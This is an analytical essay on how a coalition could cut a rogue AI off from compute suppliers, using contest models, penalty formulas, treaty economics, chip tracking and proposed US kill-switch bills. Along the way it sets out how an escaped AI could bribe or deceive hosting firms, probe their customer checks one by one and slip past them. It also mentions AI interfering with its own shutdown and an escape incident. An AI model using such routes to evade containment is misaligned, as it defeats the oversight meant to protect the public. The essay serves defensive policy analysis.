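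Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a contest in which a defender has to win on all of n fronts and an attacker has to win on only one. In a cutoff, each front would be a supplier. The coalition spends money to keep the supplier loyal or alert, and the AI spends money to bribe or deceive it.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the model in full. Both sides decide at the same moment how much to spend on each front. If the defender spends x and the attacker spends y, the defender wins that front with probability

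x ÷ (x + y)

A side that spends 30 against the other's 10 therefore wins three times out of four. Neither side gets back what it spends. The defender receives a prize D if it wins every front, and the attacker receives a prize A if it wins at least one.

If D is at least (n − 1) × A, both sides spend something on every front. The defender's chance of winning them all is then

(D ÷ (A + D))ⁿ

If D is smaller than that, the defender sometimes gives up without spending anything, and its average gain is zero. The table shows the formulas' results when isolation is worth 10 to the coalition and avoiding it is worth 1 to the AI.

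| Number of fronts | Chance that the coalition gives up at once | Chance that it wins every front | Coalition's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 91% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 62% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 39% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 47% | 19% | 0 |
| 100 | 90% | 4% | 0 |

With ten fronts, the coalition spends ten times as much as the AI and still usually loses. With 100 fronts, the coalition gains nothing on average unless isolation is worth more than 99 times as much to the coalition as escape is to the AI. Clark and Konrad found that a defender with an advantage on every front also ends up with nothing if there are enough fronts.

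In another version of the model, whichever side spends more on a front is certain to win it. Kovenock and colleagues report that the attacker then attacks at most one front, chosen at random. The defender can make every front safe by spending A on each, because an attacker never gains by spending more than its prize is worth. This costs n × A, the same as the coalition's bill in the bribery example. With five fronts and the same prizes as before, the attacker makes no attack half of the time.

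Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University, using four fronts. In the first version, the attacker should in theory attack all four. Students in that role did so less than a quarter of the time, and more than half of the time they attacked one front or none. Perhaps people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one is enough. A rogue AI might also have reason to approach only one supplier, because one offer is easier to keep secret than a hundred.

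Some of the model's assumptions make the coalition's task look easier than it would be with real suppliers. In the model, a single defender pays for everything, whereas the members of a real coalition would argue over who should pay. Both sides also commit at the same time. Arce and colleagues defend this assumption for terrorism because a government can hide its guards or move them around. But a rogue AI might be able to test one hosting firm's customer checks and then try the next firm, learning as it went.

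Other assumptions are too harsh on the coalition. The model sets no budget limit for either side, so an AI that values its survival highly can spend heavily. In practice, a newly escaped AI might have very little money, while governments would have a great deal. The model also assumes that the outcome on one front doesn't affect the others, but a firm that caught the AI could warn everybody else. And because losing one front means losing everything, the model fits an AI that can get all it needs from one supplier better than an AI that needs fifty.

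The most important difference is that the fronts in the model, such as a stretch of wall, make no choices. A hosting firm chooses whether to sell and cares what happens to it afterwards, so the coalition can threaten it as well as outbid the AI.

### Penalties

In 1980 the sociologist Pamela Oliver compared rewards and punishments as ways of getting people to contribute to a common cause. A group has to reward everyone who cooperates, so the cost rises as more people do, but it has to punish only those who refuse. Rewards therefore suit efforts that need a few contributors, and punishments suit those that need everyone.

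Under the weakest-link rule, isolating a rogue AI requires every supplier to refuse to sell to it. Paying 100 suppliers $10 million each to refuse would cost the coalition $1 billion. If they all refuse because they fear a fine, the coalition collects no fines and pays only for the inspectors who make the threat believable.

Let F be the penalty for serving the AI and d the chance of detection. A supplier that cares only about money will refuse if

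d × F > b

If a supplier would gain $10 million from selling and has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than $20 million to deter the sale. The necessary penalty rises quickly as the chance of detection falls.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to outweigh $10 million |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | $11.1 million |
| 0.5 | $20 million |
| 0.1 | $100 million |
| 0.01 | $1 billion |

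A smaller penalty may be enough for suppliers that are also afraid of the AI. By the reasoning behind the c/B rule, a supplier refuses if pB + dF is greater than the AI's offer b, where B is what isolation is worth to the supplier and p is its confidence that all the others will refuse. Suppose B is $8 million and the AI offers $10 million. Without a penalty, the supplier accepts even if it is certain the others will refuse. With an expected penalty dF of $5 million, it refuses if it is more than 62.5 per cent confident that they will. It also has more reason to be confident, because the others face the same penalty.

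Penalties deter each supplier less when many defect together. Suppose investigators can catch five defectors a year. If five firms are serving the AI, all of them may expect to be caught, and a penalty just above $10 million is enough. If 50 firms are serving it, each has at most a one in ten chance of being caught, and the penalty has to exceed $100 million. A coalition that relies on fines can therefore prevent widespread defection much more easily than it can reverse it. Oliver also warned that punishment creates hostility, which can damage the cooperation it is supposed to protect.

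Even a large penalty sometimes fails to deter a supplier, and the simplest case is a firm with too little to lose. If a small hosting company is worth $5 million, no fine can take more than that from it, so selling to the AI for $10 million is still worthwhile even if the authorities are sure to find out. Only something like a prison sentence for its managers would change that.

Service that nobody can detect is a more general problem. The AI and its supplier both want to hide the service, and one server among millions gives investigators very little to find. If the chance of detection, d, is close to zero, the expected fine, dF, is also close to zero for any fine a court would impose.

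Deceived suppliers never weigh b against dF, but the law could give them a reason to check who their customers are by punishing those that don't. If the fines for missing a rogue AI were very large, though, firms would also turn away many harmless customers to protect themselves.

The last case is a state that nobody can punish. A government that shelters a rogue AI can also shelter the firms that host it, so F is zero for all of them. Other countries could impose sanctions, but South Africa's help for Rhodesia shows how long a determined government can ignore their disapproval. The alternative is to reach an agreement with the state.

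### Treaties between unequal countries

In 2020, the environmental economists Alejandro Caparrós and Michael Finus worked out when treaties under the weakest-link rule hold. If the countries are alike, they need no treaty, because each already wants to do what is best for the group. If they differ, a treaty could make them better off as a group, but it can hold only if some countries compensate others.

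An example with invented numbers shows why. Three governments each decide how strictly to make their suppliers refuse a rogue AI. The least strict of them determines the level of isolation, Q, that everybody gets. A country that acts at strictness q gains

aQ − ½q²

where a is how much it cares about isolation. A country that could choose Q by itself would choose a. In the first group of countries a is 2, 5 and 5, and in the second it is 2, 2 and 8.

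| | First group (2, 5, 5) | Second group (2, 2, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gains without a treaty, with everyone at 2 | 2, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 14 |
| Gains at the best joint level, with everyone at 4 | 0, 12, 12 | 0, 0, 24 |
| What each would get by leaving a treaty with compensation | 2, 11.4, 11.4 | 2, 2, 14 |

Without a treaty, the total is 18 in both groups. If every country moved up to 4, the total would be 24. But the countries that care least would fall from 2 to 0, so they won't agree unless the others pay them.

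In the second group, the most eager country can pay each of the others 4 and keep 16. All three are then better off than without a treaty, and none would gain by leaving. If the paying country left, it would get only 14 and the other two would go back to 2.

The first group has more trouble, although it has the same amount to share. If one of the keen countries left, the other would still find it worthwhile to pay the reluctant one to move up to 3.5. The country that left would benefit without paying, and would get about 11.4. To keep all three in the treaty, the group would have to give them at least 2, 11.4 and 11.4, which adds up to more than the 24 available. Each keen country hopes the other will pay, as the donors did in the smallpox campaign.

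Free riding therefore returns when several countries could each pay the reluctant one. A treaty against rogue AI might be easier to hold together if one very worried power paid everybody else than if five moderately worried powers shared the cost. The example also assumes that countries can see how strict the others are, and that even the most reluctant country wants the AI somewhat isolated. A government that hoped to profit from the AI would need a much larger payment, and the AI could raise its own offer in response.

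### Watching the chips

Besides using payments and penalties to influence suppliers' choices, a coalition can limit the choices they have. In 2025, MIRI's researchers published proposals that combine customer checks with chip tracking. The proposals are meant to stop anyone from building a superhuman AI, but the same methods would make it harder for a supplier to serve a rogue AI.

Customer checks are the less intrusive of the two. A firm that rents out chips finds out who its customer is and what the chips are for, which mainly helps suppliers that would refuse if they knew the truth. Even if each check caught 90 per cent of false identities, an AI that tried 20 hosts would have an 88 per cent chance of getting past at least one. The hosts would do much better if they told each other about every applicant they rejected. A firm that wants the AI's money can also skip the check, so these rules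 still depend on the firm's consent unless somebody inspects it.

Chip tracking depends less on consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would first find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, measurements of electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because so few firms make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

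At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in those sites. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether someone was training a new model or running an existing one. A hosting firm could still want to sell to a rogue AI, but it would have to do so with an inspector present.

All this raises d in the penalty formula. A firm that handed over thousands of chips in a monitored site would almost certainly be discovered, so a penalty only slightly above b would deter it. The owner of a single eight-chip server would still escape monitoring, so the proposal would do much more to stop a rogue AI from growing than from surviving.

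Chip tracking still depends on consent, but from governments instead of firms. Scher and colleagues say an agreement must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped advanced AI development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They expect most governments to follow the two powers, either because their proposed agreement would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or because of sanctions. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient today, but accept that the political will for it does not exist.

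Gruetzemacher's loss-of-control plan is for an emergency in which the AI is already loose. His five targets are ordered from data centres to electricity, and the steps that depend least on suppliers' consent do the most harm to everybody else. To shut down one machine in a data centre, the authorities need the operator's help or need to know exactly where to send the police. If they cut the power to a whole region, it no longer matters which hosting firms there wanted to sell.

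Measures at the far end of this scale would act on the whole world at once. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, assessed three of them in November 2025: setting off a nuclear weapon high above the Earth so that its electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics below, shutting down the global internet, and releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. He concluded that these options were unlikely to be reliable.

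That conclusion seems right. Shutting down the internet would also bring back the original difficulty, since network operators in many countries would have to switch off together, and it would not stop a copy running on a local server. Vermeer's assessment suggests that a coalition that neglected customer checks and chip tracking could not expect to make up for it later with one drastic act. It does not count against those measures themselves, which people would set up long before an emergency.

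### Whom the American bills would bind

No country has anything like MIRI's system. In the United States, members of Congress proposed several laws in 2026 for stopping a dangerous AI, most of which concern developers. None of those described here had passed by late November.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. A company would have to keep the ability to stop such a system if it offered the system to others and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office said no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down.

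After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict the system or switch it off. Such incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, getting hold of its own weights without permission, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. This is close to the best arrangement for protecting users of a harmless system without giving a dangerous one time to move.

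A daily penalty of that size would probably be enough for the companies the bill covers. They are large and well known, and the bill provides for inspections after an order, so d would be close to 1. A company that held out for ten days could owe $200 million.

But these companies are not the suppliers the objection is about, and a developer cannot switch off a copy of its AI on somebody else's server. The bill might cover a cloud company that sold access to the model and earned enough from it, but it would not cover a power company or a firm that only rented out the server. The Secretary would have to revise the definitions every year and might be able to widen them, but would also have to consider the burden on small businesses.

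The bill might not have applied to the escape that came to light just before Lieu introduced it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

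Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also bind developers. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, but the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected. He feared that the requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks instead.

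ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes two more bills from the same month. Congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced one in the House that has the same name as Kennedy's. The other, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. One of its backers, Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see the agents now running in American networks or verify who built them. Good standards could help suppliers with this problem, but standards alone would not punish a firm that chose not to check.

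The proposal that comes closest to binding suppliers is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would forbid people to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligent system. A new government department could order dangerous systems off the internet or have them disabled. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, including some who did not work for an AI company. The threat of prison can deter the owner of a small hosting firm who would risk a fine, but it would not stop a host that didn't know what it was running.

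| Bill | Main target | Who could order a shutdown | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that offer costly AI systems to others | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee, late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Developers selling advanced models | The developer | Fast-track attempt failed, 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody directly; it calls for standards | Nobody | Introduced 15 September |
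| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anyone who develops, deploys, acquires or distributes such a system | A new federal department | In committee |

The Kill Switch Act seems to have the best prospects. In October, the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie joined Lieu in supporting a kill switch, and both hoped Congress would act before its new members took their seats on 3 January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, and Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that he still wanted the bill passed in that session. The bill had not left the Homeland Security Committee.

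### One order to one company

The June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone was an export control, issued under a law meant for something else. It barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, and did not require the company to switch anything off.

Under the penalty formula, this was about the easiest case a government could face. Anthropic had not published the weights, so cutting off its models required only that one company obey. Defying the order would have been obvious, because any of the company's hundreds of millions of users could have reported that the models were still running. It would also have been ruinous, because the company had a known address and large assets in the United States.

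The government could also lift its controls in stages. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted all the controls. OpenAI held back the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of approved partners. The report mentions no formal order in that case, and a request may be enough when a firm knows that an order could follow.

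Anthropic objected to the procedure as well as to the order itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The letter it received gave no details of the security concern. This matters for a coalition because a supplier that has lost money to an unexplained order may be slower to obey the next one, or may move some of its business to a country where such orders don't apply.

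If a rogue AI were running on rented machines, officials would have to repeat the June order for every firm that might be hosting it, in every country where those firms operate. They might not know most of the addresses.
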